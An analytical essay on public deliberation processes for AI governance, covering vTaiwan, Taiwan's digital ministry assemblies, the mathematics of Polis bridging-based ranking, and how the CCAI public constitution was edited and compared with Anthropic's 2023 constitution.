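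Overreliance became one of the four main findings, and the recommendation on evaluations was about measuring it. The survey alone supports this emphasis less than the top ranking suggests. The winning statement is as much about understanding AI as about relying on it, and the category of statements about AI's effects on abilities such as critical thinking ranked 12th out of 15. The six volunteers who met OpenAI may have influenced this finding more than the other 994 people.

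OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. In its response, it pointed to existing work, such as its discussion of overreliance when it released GPT-4, its grant program and its network of outside testers. It also said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but the published results don't show their choices separately. Andresen had written a month earlier that the pilot would inform OpenAI's model evaluations and release criteria, but OpenAI announced no specific new evaluation in its response and didn't mention release criteria.

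### A second round that began with OpenAI's question

Recursive Public, one of OpenAI's ten grant projects, was supposed to make such changes of agenda routine. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran it with the vTaiwan community and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which people first identify priorities on Polis, followed by a narrower "deep dive" on the contentious ones. The results go to decision-makers and back to the participants, who can start the process again.

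The team recruited through its own networks, newsletters and social media. It counted 528 people in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan, but also says that a little over 700 took part in the online consultations. In the international group, 52% were from the UK, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. The team didn't aim for a representative sample, because vTaiwan tries to bring together the people with a stake in an issue. When Taiwan debated how to regulate Uber, for example, vTaiwan made sure to include Uber drivers and taxi drivers.

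In the first round, participants could name any priority, and they went well beyond the behaviour of chatbots. They proposed using AI against poaching, limiting its energy use, preventing an arms race and paying people for their data. The team used a language model to group the statements by meaning. The software gave two groups almost the same label, so an analyst renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism".

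Before mapping the 389 statements, the team removed those with five or fewer votes and those on which fewer than 75% of voters had given the same answer, leaving 250. The team then described geopolitics and international governance as notably more divisive than digital rights, but every statement left on the map had broad agreement for or against it. The filter would have removed the most contested statements, the ones a deep dive is meant to explore.

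In the deep dive, vTaiwan and Chatham House asked what principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and local cultural or legal differences, and whether its answers should depend on where people use it. They had already picked this question from OpenAI's list in their grant proposal and planned to begin with it. The first, agenda-setting round let participants raise other subjects, but it didn't determine what the team asked next.

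The two questions led to very different levels of agreement:

| Question | Group | Statements | Statements with at least 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities for governing AI | International | 389 | 307 (79%) |
| Human rights and local differences | Youth | 51 | 2 (4%) |
| Human rights and local differences | Taiwan | 75 | 43 (57%) |

Devine and colleagues suggest that people who agree on broad questions may disagree when they consider narrower decisions. This is plausible, but the participants also differed. The Taiwanese group agreed far more than the youth group on the same question, so the question can't explain the whole difference.

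The youth group was also less divided than the table suggests. Leaving out passes, 79% rejected the idea that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries, but this majority doesn't count as agreement with the statement. 58% thought that AI tools should reflect local traditions in very religious countries. Many participants evidently accepted some adaptation to local culture, but not on women's rights.

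In Taiwan, the team summarised the online results and used them to choose three topics for a follow-up meeting of about 40 people: data use and privacy, bias and discrimination, and localisation and governance. The original question hadn't mentioned privacy. It had named LGBTQ and women's rights, which no longer appeared as a separate topic.

Participants at the meeting disagreed on whether an AI should adapt its answers to a user's location, but most thought users should be able to switch between different outputs. The original question had hardly invited this answer, which shifted the issue to who makes the choice. The team didn't ask participants the same questions before and after the meeting, so nobody knows whether they formed this view there or already held it.

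Another 36 people added their opinions online after the meeting. Devine and colleagues acknowledged that they would need a longer project to test properly how one process can feed into another.

### Workshops in Taipei and Tainan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies in May 2023, and its first process also moved from online voting to discussion. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* reports that 403 people cast 8,591 votes on Polis by 1 August. They largely agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources (95%) and that civil servants should have training before using AI at work (92%). They were split on whether the world was heading for a "no-truth era" (42% agreed and 36% disagreed).

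The organisers used the votes, particularly on the divisive statements, along with news and research to choose six topics for two workshops: the government's use of AI, regulation, identifying AI-generated information, open data, intellectual property, and education and human thinking. The 95 participants were mainly volunteers from the ministry's Ideathon, an event for collecting ideas, and invited experts. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design.

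Members of the organising team introduced the subject with a short play. In one scene, an office worker uses AI to enter a photo competition less than ten hours before the deadline, and a judge finds that parts of the image come from other people's work. The groups then discussed AI's effects on society before turning to laws, government plans and competitions that might help.

The ministry observed that the discussion gradually moved from AI's effects towards policy tools. However, it had scheduled the second half for policy tools, so the move doesn't show that participants set a new agenda. Most groups in one workshop saw no need for competitions to have separate categories for work made with AI, while the other workshop considered them necessary. Different people attended each workshop, so this difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

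The Collective Intelligence Project had expected the results to structure the Ideathon and enter policy over the next year. The ministry planned to revise one of the topics for use in submissions to the next Ideathon. It was more cautious about policy, writing that only implementation could show whether the discussions had made a difference.

### The 2024 assembly on false information

On 23 March 2024, the ministry held a much larger assembly on how online platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. According to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the four main questions covered whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and improve standards.

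To recruit people, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages from an official government number and received 1,760 valid responses. According to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), 447 people attended and 436 completed surveys both before and after. They met online in 44 small groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital jobs.

The participants recruited by random text message weren't very typical of Taiwan's population. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that 88% of them had a college education or higher. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workers. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which doesn't correct for either difference.

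The organisers set the four main questions, but each group could choose two more to put to a panel of experts. The ministry summarised the groups' questions as ten concerns. Participants asked how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies, and whether the fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. They also asked how a government could judge whether AI-generated content was true without suppressing free speech. The organisers had asked whether to supervise platforms more, and some participants wanted to know whether the government could do so fairly.

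Unlike the June 2023 survey, this assembly asked the same people for their opinions twice. The table shows the share who supported each proposal. The earlier figures are calculated from the changes the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Platforms should show users lessons on recognising sources and AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% |
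| The government should suspend AI systems that violate information standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| The government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is far too large to be chance. Perhaps experts or other participants pointed out that disclosure could help scammers avoid detection, but the ministry doesn't explain the change. The smaller falls are harder to interpret because support started at around 90%, so it had more room to fall than to rise, and the ministry reports no control group.

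The ministry's summary highlighted a rise of 2.6 points in support for detecting AI-generated content but left out the assembly's clearest change of opinion, a fall of 27.5 points in support for requiring companies to publish their algorithms. Participedia did the same. In an earlier news item, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, the ministry had recommended transparent regulation and more public involvement in making the rules. That recommendation is consistent with the survey, since people can want the government to publish its standards without wanting companies to have to publish their algorithms.

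On 17 April, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies. The companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre, and described tools they already had or would soon introduce for identifying AI-generated content. The ministry also linked the assembly to a draft anti-fraud law that would make online advertising platforms responsible for ensuring that the advertisements they publish contain no fraudulent content and disclose any deepfakes of people. The ministry presented the draft as in line with public expectations, which is a weaker claim than saying that the assembly had caused it.

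Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, later described a more direct connection between the participants' vote and the law. Tang said that three proposals survived a final vote, and that more than 85% of participants were happy with them and the rest could live with them, "so, it became law". Tang added that deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025, according to official sources.

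The ministry's record describes surveys on many separate proposals, but no final vote on a package of three. It also shows that the cabinet had already proposed the draft law when the ministry published the assembly's results. The assembly may have helped the law pass by showing lawmakers that the public supported action against deepfakes. To show that the assembly changed the law, one would need to compare the draft from before 23 March with the final text and find a provision that came from the participants.

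## How does ranking by agreement across groups change which answers win?

Organisers can change which statements win by counting the same votes differently. A simple count favours statements that most people support, including ones that nearly everyone in a smaller group rejects. CCAI and the Collective Dialogues team used bridging-based ranking, which favours statements with support in every group.

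*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a paper about Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, says such rankings are meant to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". Most of them measure only whether groups that would normally disagree both approve of a statement. This is useful, but two groups can approve of the same statement without understanding each other any better.

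### How Polis finds the groups

Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of CCAI's table was empty. An algorithm can't easily compare two people who voted on different statements, so Polis fills each empty cell with that statement's average vote, according to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026). A typical CCAI participant cast about 38 votes, and Polis filled in the other 237.

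The next step, principal component analysis, reduces the 275 columns to two. It first finds the voting pattern that accounts for the most difference between participants. Suppose people who want an AI to put the common good first also tend to want it to help marginalised communities, while other people reject both ideas. One number per person can then summarise both votes. A second number captures the largest remaining pattern. The two numbers place each participant on a map near people who voted similarly.

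A clustering algorithm called k-means then divides the map into opinion groups. It starts with a guess at the centre of each group and assigns every participant to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Polis also chooses the number of groups, which was two for CCAI. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), it can report only two to five. Even people with nearly identical views would therefore be split into at least two groups.

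For each statement, Polis then estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees. Passing counts the same as disagreeing here. A handful of votes can easily give a misleading result, so the estimate needs smoothing, which moves it towards one half when there are few votes. A common formula is:

estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

If three out of three people agree, smoothing gives 80% instead of 100%. If 90 out of 100 agree, it gives 89%, so it hardly matters once there are many votes. Huang and colleagues call their figures estimated probabilities but don't give the formula behind them.

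Finally, group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the estimates for a statement *s*:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

### When the most popular statement loses

Suppose 80% of voters are in one group and 20% are in the other. Statement A has 90% support in both groups, so it has 90% support overall and a GAC of 0.81. Statement B has 98% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one, which gives it 92.4% overall but a GAC of 0.686. B would win a simple count, but only A would pass CCAI's cut-off of 0.723.

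B fails because 30% of the smaller group don't agree with it, though those people are just 6% of all voters. Overall, more voters decline to support A (10%) than B (7.6%). Huang and colleagues chose GAC to protect smaller groups from the "tyranny of the majority", and in this example it protects the smaller group.

The cut-off is equivalent to about 85% support in each of two groups. A statement with unanimous support in one group would still need 72% in the other. Although this is a high bar, the median statement in CCAI fell just short of it, scoring 0.70, equivalent to about 84% in each group. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

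GAC ignores group size, so it differs most from a simple count when one group is much larger than the other. If the groups are the same size, it can penalise disagreement between them only slightly. A statement with 100% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.80, while a statement with 90% in both scores 0.81. Both have 90% support overall, and the 20-point gap between the groups lowers the first one's score by only 0.01.

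If CCAI's two groups were similar in size, a simple count would probably have produced most of the same principles, but Huang and colleagues don't report which statements would have been selected that way.

### Judging a statement by its least favourable group

Konya and colleagues used a different bridging score for their collective dialogues, called max-min agreement. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the levels of agreement with an answer in each group, its score is:

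*b* = min(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

These groups were demographic, unlike Polis's opinion groups. Konya and colleagues compare the rule to the egalitarian idea of judging a society by how its worst-off member fares, with each group treated as one member.

The same figure went into the justification score, which the team used to rank GPT-4's draft clauses, but they made the final choice by hand, so a low score didn't automatically exclude a clause. The clause on linking to reputable medical sources, for example, came from an answer with an agreement of 0.6, so in at least one demographic group an estimated 40% didn't agree with that answer. In CCAI, a statement with 60% support in each of the two groups would have a GAC of 0.36, half the cut-off.

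They were also candid about the weaknesses of max-min agreement. It takes no account of how large a group is, and the least agreeable group completely determines the score. They therefore proposed a more flexible formula, a weighted average of the groups' agreement:

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^β

Here *s*ⱼ is group *j*'s share of the population. Raising β gives larger groups more influence, and raising α gives more influence to groups that like the statement less. The formula gives ordinary overall agreement when α is 0 and β is 1, and max-min agreement when β is 0 and α is very large. Setting α to 0 and β to ½ weights each group by the square root of its size, a compromise between counting people equally and counting groups equally.

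| Rule | Statement A (90% and 90%) | Statement B (98% and 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 90% | 92.4% |
| Groups weighted by the square root of their size | 90% | 88.7% |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.81 | 0.686 |
| Max-min agreement | 90% | 70% |

B wins only if every person counts equally. Konya and colleagues call the choice of rule an open question. Calculation can't settle it, because the choice depends on how much extra weight a small group deserves.

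GAC and max-min agreement can also pick different winners. On GAC, a statement with 99% support in one group and 80% in the other beats one with 86% in both, by 0.79 to 0.74, but it loses on max-min agreement. Such cases may be rare in practice. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, report that the lower of two groups' agreement rates closely tracked their product in the Polis data they examined.

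The two rules give very different scores when there are many groups. A statement with 90% support in each of 20 demographic groups has a max-min score of 0.90 but a GAC score of 0.12, because GAC multiplies the 20 figures. GAC therefore makes sense only with few groups, or for comparing statements within one process.

### What the public's list left undecided

The two seed statements that ranked the common good and individual liberty against each other failed because CCAI's opinion groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues also list statements that failed because they had little support overall, such as "AI should have emotion" and a demand that developers not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

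The statements with little support would have lost under almost any rule. The two on liberty and the common good might well have lost a simple vote count too, because a statement that sharply divides people rarely gets 85% support overall unless the objecting group is small.

Milder versions of both values passed, but without an order of priority between them. One principle in the Public constitution favours the response that most encourages "the common good between humans", and another favours the one that most respects human autonomy. Suppose someone with a mild fever asks a chatbot whether to go to a friend's crowded wedding. The constitution supports telling them to stay at home, which serves the common good, but it also supports explaining the risk and leaving the decision to them, which respects their autonomy.

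Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also argue that broad agreement makes it less likely that some group will reject the principles. That seems right, and a rule putting the common good first would have been hard on people who had voted against it. But without the rule, the model still has to answer the person with the fever, and the participants had less say in how it does so.

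Konya and colleagues recognised the same problem in their own process, which has no direct way to handle an issue that requires a decision when no consensus exists. They suggest either switching to a simple count in such cases, or using bridging only during the discussion, to show participants what they have in common, and counting approvals at the end. Either option would produce a decision, but it would also let the majority have its way on the questions where a minority is most likely to need protection.

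### Do vague statements have an advantage?

A rule that rewards agreement in every group may favour statements that are too vague for anyone to reject. The Public constitution includes principles favouring the response that is "most acceptable", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one with "the most good qualities". Few people would probably vote against these principles, but they probably also give little guidance on how a chatbot should behave.

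Dong and colleagues tested whether ambiguity helps a statement win support from both sides. It plausibly could, because people can support the same vague rule while each expecting it to work in their favour. To measure ambiguity, they had language models invent difficult cases and play people with different backgrounds, such as a university administrator and a student activist in a debate about campus speech. Each simulated person judged whether a statement permitted or prohibited each case.

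A statement's disagreement score for a case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the statement permits the case. The score is 1 if the judgements are evenly split, 0.36 if 90% say the statement permits the case, and 0 if everyone agrees. A statement's ambiguity is its average score across all the cases.

Dong and colleagues applied this measure to four Polis conversations, one about regulating ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous statements did not have reliably more support across the two main opinion groups in any of the four. The researchers suggest that people may want to know what a proposal would mean in practice before they support it.

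A similar pattern appeared in an earlier British experiment, in which an AI system wrote statements meant to express common ground in small groups. The more ambiguous the statement, the fewer people strongly agreed with it and the more people slightly agreed or were neutral. Disagreement changed little, so vague wording seems to have weakened some people's support without winning over many opponents.

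This is decent evidence against the idea that vagueness wins votes, but it has important limits. The simulated people's scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with real people's scores on 20 policies about speech at US universities, and the researchers didn't check the simulated scores against real people's judgements in the Polis data. The results are also correlations, so other features of the statements, such as length, could have hidden an effect of vagueness.

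A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous. "The AI should never sexually harass users" is fairly clear, and hardly anyone would oppose it. Bridging-based ranking favours uncontroversial statements by design, even if it doesn't favour vague ones. Besides, proposals for regulating Uber have winners and losers, while many of CCAI's statements describe an AI's character, so a similar test on CCAI's released votes would be more informative.

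Blandness also affects what the high agreement in CCAI means. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarisation index for each statement, equal to 1 minus the difference between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes. The median index was 0.25, which a statement would get if, for example, 84% agreed, 9% disagreed and 7% passed. They concluded that participants largely agreed on how chatbots should behave, and that public participation might "transcend partisan divides".

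But the index depends on the statements as much as on the public. People who disagree bitterly about politics would still get a low score if most of the statements were about being honest and kind. The results also can't show whether Republicans and Democrats agreed. Polis forms its groups from votes, not party membership, and Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the results by demographic group, partly for privacy reasons. Konya and colleagues provide better evidence on this because they reported support for their policies by party.

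### Minorities that don't form a group

OpenAI reported that a few people in every Collective Dialogues session opposed any restriction on an AI assistant's answers. Bridging-based ranking is supposed to protect people like them, but the version the team used probably wouldn't have helped them.

Suppose 10% of participants oppose every restriction and are spread evenly across ages, religions and parties, while everyone else supports a clause limiting medical advice. Agreement is then 90% in every demographic group, so the clause gets a high max-min score of 90% and the opponents have no influence. If the same 10% formed their own opinion group, the clause's GAC would be almost 0, and they would have a veto even though no one had changed a vote.

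But Polis might not put them in a separate group. It groups people by the main divisions in their votes, so people who agree with everyone else about honesty and racism could easily end up in a larger group. As Grossi points out, the clusters may fit some participants badly. Polis also uses principal component analysis, which wasn't designed for data as simple as agree and disagree votes.

A statement also needs more support in each group when there are more groups. To reach 0.723, it needs about 85% support in each of two groups, 90% in each of three, or 94% in each of five. With 85% in each of three groups, it would score only 0.61 and miss the cut-off. A third group could have changed the order of CCAI's statements, but it wouldn't have left the constitution nearly empty. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had enough ideas, so the cut-off would have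 fallen too.

A statement with 95% support in the first group and 80% in the second scores 0.76 when the two are multiplied, so it beats a rival with 85% and 88%, which scores 0.75. If the algorithm splits the second group into two halves with the same views as before, the first statement's score falls to 0.61 and its rival's to 0.66, so the rival wins. Splitting a group gives its members' views more weight, even when the two halves don't disagree about anything. Max-min agreement doesn't have this particular problem, because the rival would win both times.

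Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that the groups in the exported data can't be reproduced from the votes alone. One reason is that Polis updates its previous grouping when new votes arrive instead of starting afresh, so the final groups can depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once a conversation has closed. Other researchers could do the same with CCAI's released votes to check whether they find the same two groups.

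Ranking by agreement doesn't require fixed groups. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the algorithm that selects Twitter's crowd-written corrective notes. The algorithm places people along a continuous range of viewpoints and looks for notes that people in different parts of the range find helpful. In surveys, it was better than a method without bridging at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. This approach avoids choosing the number of groups, but the algorithm still has to estimate each person's position from incomplete ratings.

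Missing votes also make the GAC uncertain. Suppose the 139 or so votes on an average CCAI statement came equally from two groups, and true support was 85% in both. By chance alone, the statement's GAC could easily fall anywhere between about 0.62 and 0.82. The average score for all statements was 0.64, so a statement whose true score was at the cut-off could have scored no better than average. The uncertainty would be greater if one group was much smaller than the other. Showing the statements near the cut-off to a few hundred more people would have reduced it.

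### A statement for each sizeable group

Ranking by agreement across groups can leave nearly everyone without a comment they support. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example with 12 people in two groups of six, who have to choose three of five comments. The first comment is popular in one group and the second in the other, but neither has any support in the opposite group, so both have a max-min score of 0. One person from each group approves of all three remaining comments, which gives each a score of one sixth. Max-min agreement therefore selects the three comments that only those two people like, and the other ten people get no comment they approve of.

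Nothing like this extreme case could have happened in CCAI, where every winning statement had the support of at least 72% of each group. The case is more relevant to subjects on which people share few views, where the best bridging statement may still be unpopular.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by one of OpenAI's grant teams, produces a short list of statements, or slate, in which each sizeable group of like-minded people has a statement that represents them. It doesn't look for statements that everyone can accept. If a slate has five statements for 1,000 people, each statement represents 200 of them. Those 200 don't need to be the same age or support the same party, and no algorithm has to cluster them first.

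The paper calls its guarantee balanced justified representation. The process assigns every participant to one of the statements, with about the same number of people for each. The guarantee is that no 200 people will all rate their assigned statement below some level while all rating the same alternative at or above that level. So 200 people who oppose all restrictions on AI would be entitled to a statement they like. If there were only 50 of them, the slate would need 20 statements to guarantee them one.

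A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any new statement, based on what they have already said, and writes statements that a given set of people should like. The process looks for a statement with strong support among 200 people, adds it to the slate and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 800, and continues until everyone has a statement. Because the model can write new statements, the slate may include common ground that no participant had put into words.

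Setting people aside also helps avoid repetition. GAC scores each statement separately, so near-copies of a popular idea can all win. Huang and colleagues had to combine or sort through 13 statements about facts and honesty and 10 about objectivity. Under the slate method, supporters of the first statement on honesty would no longer count toward the next choice, leaving room for another subject.

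The team tested the method by condensing a large collection of free-text opinions into a slate of statements. The model consistently wrote statements with high agreement, but the guarantee also depends on how well the model predicts what people think. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), a critical review of such methods, calls this method the only one so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The mathematics can be verified, but participants would still need to check the model's predictions about them.

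A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. For example, if each prediction can be wrong by up to half a point on a seven-point scale, the guarantee may rule out complaints only from groups that would be at least a full point better off with an alternative. The group may also have to be somewhat larger if the model doesn't find the best statement. The new version can also give each statement a weight, such as its length, and cap the total, so a long statement needs more supporters than a short one.

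There is some evidence that people prefer this approach to Polis. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), who showed different summaries of opinion to a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by the summary from a social choice algorithm than by the one from Polis. That seems natural, since a summary with a statement for each sizeable group is more likely to include the reader's own view. They wouldn't necessarily prefer a chatbot trained on that summary.

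*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules of both kinds on several democratic criteria, including how much the chosen opinions repeat each other. Each baseline rule does best on the criterion it was built for. For example, max-min agreement is best at finding consensus between political groups, and a simple count is best at finding the most approved opinions. Organisers therefore need to know what the list is for before they choose a rule.

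A slate is a good way to show a developer what the public thinks, including where people disagree, but it's harder to use as a constitution. A slate drawn from CCAI's votes might have included both the statement putting the common good first and the one putting individual liberty first, if each had enough committed supporters. A model can't fully follow both when, for example, someone with a fever asks whether to go to a wedding.

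As a compromise, Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and having training draw on each one in proportion to its GAC or another score. A statement with a score of 0.36 would then have come up half as often as one with 0.72. Contested views would have had some influence, though opposing principles might have largely cancelled each other out.

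## How did the public's constitution come to differ from Anthropic's own?

The two constitutions differ partly because the public wanted different things, and partly because each was put together differently. Anthropic's employees compiled their list from existing documents and their own research, and adjusted it when their models behaved badly. The public's list came from a single vote. Researchers then shortened it, merged similar statements and reworded the rest, partly to make the list resemble Anthropic's.

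Four people turned the votes into a constitution: Huang and Siddarth from the Collective Intelligence Project, and Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli from Anthropic. Half of the editors therefore worked for the company whose own list they would compare with the public's. But they published the mergers and both final lists, so readers can check most of their work.

### The origins of Anthropic's list

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023) groups the 58 principles of the Standard constitution by where they came from:

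| Source | Principles |
|---|---|
| The UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 8 |
| Apple's terms of service | 4 |
| An effort to include non-Western perspectives | 4 |
| Rules for Sparrow, a chatbot by the AI lab DeepMind | 11 |
| Anthropic's own research | 31 |

Anthropic developed many of its principles by trial and error. A broad one about being harmless and ethical worked remarkably well, while much longer, more specific ones tended to work less well. When some models became judgemental or annoying, Anthropic added principles against sounding "preachy" or "condescending".

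CCAI's participants wrote and voted on rules without seeing a model trained on them, so they couldn't notice when a rule backfired and add another to correct it. The comparison with Anthropic's list would have been fairer if participants had tried the Public model and then revised their list in a second round.

The comparison also applies only to Anthropic's 2023 list. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had published a new constitution, a detailed document about Claude's character and values.

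### Ninety-five ideas

After moderation, 275 public statements remained. To decide how many to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's list and found 95. They then split the public's statements into ideas too, and took them in order of group-aware consensus, highest first, until they had 95. Two people split the statements separately and settled their disagreements by consensus.

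Huang and colleagues chose this limit mainly to reduce the risk that training would fail. They hadn't changed the training algorithms, which they knew worked with a list like Anthropic's. Matching the two lists would also make the models easier to compare. They acknowledged that there was no "true" number of statements.

Matching the number of ideas in the two constitutions seems reasonable for a first experiment, but it meant that the length of Anthropic's list determined how many of the public's ideas were included. Ideas are also hard to count. One of Anthropic's principles covers privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights and rights of association, which could be counted as anything from one idea to six. Counting it as one would have lowered the total and removed a few of the public's statements. The researchers also considered matching the number of principles, which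 would have given the public's list 58 principles instead of 75.

Later research suggests that they could have been less cautious about length. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on only 15 of the 58 principles in an existing constitution, apparently Anthropic's, and the model still did well on tests of safety, reasoning and maths. *C3AI* used a different model and selected the 15 principles carefully, so its results don't show that any short list would work, but a constitution evidently doesn't need 95 ideas.

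### From a statement to a principle

Three people separately merged similar statements and resolved their differences by consensus. The researchers then reworded the results by hand to fit Constitutional AI's template, "Choose the response that…". They hadn't asked the public to write in this form because they thought "The AI should…" was clearer and more natural.

The table shows five sets of statements alongside their final wording. Huang and colleagues don't say which principle came from which statement, but the matches are fairly clear.

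| Statements people voted on | Final principle: "Choose the response that…" |
|---|---|
| "AI should be easily understandable"; "The ai should give clear and concise answers" | "is most easily understandable, and that gives clear and concise answers" |
| "Ai should not lie" | "is as truthful as possible" |
| "The AI should never provide misinformation" | "is least intended to provide misinformation" |
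| "AI should never control humans"; "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans"; "AI should not rule human" | "is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity"; "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans" | is "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" (worded as a question) |

The first principle is faithful to what people wrote, but the researchers changed the meaning of the one on misinformation by adding the word "intended". Participants had agreed that the chatbot should never provide misinformation, which would include confidently repeating a false rumour about a vaccine without meaning to mislead. The final wording arguably only discourages misinforming people on purpose. The effect is probably limited, since another principle favours the response that "least endorses misinformation".

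In the last two rows, the merger changed the subject from what an AI wants to what it does. Participants had said that an AI shouldn't have the *ambition* to rule people or *wish* to eradicate them, but the merged versions mention only its actions. The researchers had therefore edited out two of the public's statements about an AI's own desires, which are one of the main subjects on which the two constitutions differ.

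Another merger of statements shifted responsibility from users towards the AI. One participant wrote that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", which is at least partly a demand on the people using it. The researchers combined this with two statements about the AI being good, and the final principle favours the response "most oriented towards the good" without mentioning how people use the AI.

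The template also turned fixed standards into comparisons. Someone who agrees that an AI should be respectful may be satisfied once it is polite, but a grader model told to pick the *most* respectful response will keep choosing between two polite ones. Training on its choices could reward more respect than anyone asked for. Similarly, "never" became "least likely", so the grader has to favour one response even if both are bad. Anthropic's list uses similar wording, but Anthropic could add a principle when it saw a model overdoing things.

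Huang and colleagues considered a template that would have kept each statement intact: "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X". They rejected it because it departed from the style they knew would work. The template would still have forced a choice between two responses, but it would not have added the word "intended". Since they aimed to represent the public's views, it was probably the better option, or at least worth a small test.

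Kyrychenko and colleagues left the Public constitution out of their study because researchers had modified it, and used some of the public's original statements instead. A language model standardised these and other statements and turned them into 185 principles. When Kyrychenko's team checked the results by hand, 88.5% needed no changes. One that did was "Choose the response that seems like a friend", which should have said that the assistant seems like a friend. Automatic rewording may reduce the influence of the researchers' opinions, but someone still has to compare every principle with the original statement.

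### Why merging matters

Merging changes how much influence an idea has in training. According to Anthropic, the model draws one principle from the constitution each time it compares two responses. If it draws each principle equally often, an idea that appears in six principles will come up six times as often as one that appears in a single principle.

Anthropic's list is repetitive. The word "harmless" appears six times, and 19 of the 58 principles, about a third, mention harm in some form, compared with five of the public's 75. The real gap is smaller, because the public's list also has words such as "dangerous" and "toxic", but Anthropic's list clearly gives harm more weight.

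Huang and colleagues noticed this repetition and decided to allow less of it in the public's list. Some participants had probably submitted similar ideas without seeing each other's, and the researchers didn't want an idea to gain weight by accident. They also didn't know how well training would work with a long, repetitive list. But they recognised that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved the majority's opinions, and they were unsure whether they had made the right trade-off.

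These are some of the subjects they merged:

| Subject | Statements before merging | Principles after |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, facts and honesty | 13 | 8 |
| Objectivity | 10 | 4 |
| Humans' position above AI | 9 | 5 |
| Avoiding harm | 6 | 3 |
| Racism and sexism | 3 | 1 |
| Access for people with disabilities | 3 | 1 |

The researchers merged about 70 statements into 34 principles. The other 41 principles seem to have come from one statement each, so an unmerged list would have had roughly 110 entries. Objectivity would have made up about 9% of that list instead of 5%, and access for people with disabilities would have had about twice its final share. The public's list is known for emphasising both subjects, and it would have emphasised them more without merging.

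Merging similar statements was still defensible, because their number depended on what the moderators had let through and what each participant happened to see, not just on how much people cared. But the merged list doesn't measure how much people cared either, because Polis didn't ask them to choose between statements. The principle favouring the "least scary" response therefore has the same weight as the one that discourages self-harm, which few participants would probably have wanted.

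Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others. They could have asked each participant, at the end, to pick the five most important statements from those they had agreed with. They could then have repeated the popular choices in the public's list, much as Anthropic's list repeats the idea of being harmless.

### Comparing the two lists

The researchers estimated that the two lists overlap by roughly 50%. They independently tagged each principle with one or two words, such as "objectivity", then looked for matches and discussed the borderline cases. One such case was the public's principle against sexual harassment, which they counted as overlapping with Anthropic's principle against responses that are "negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful".

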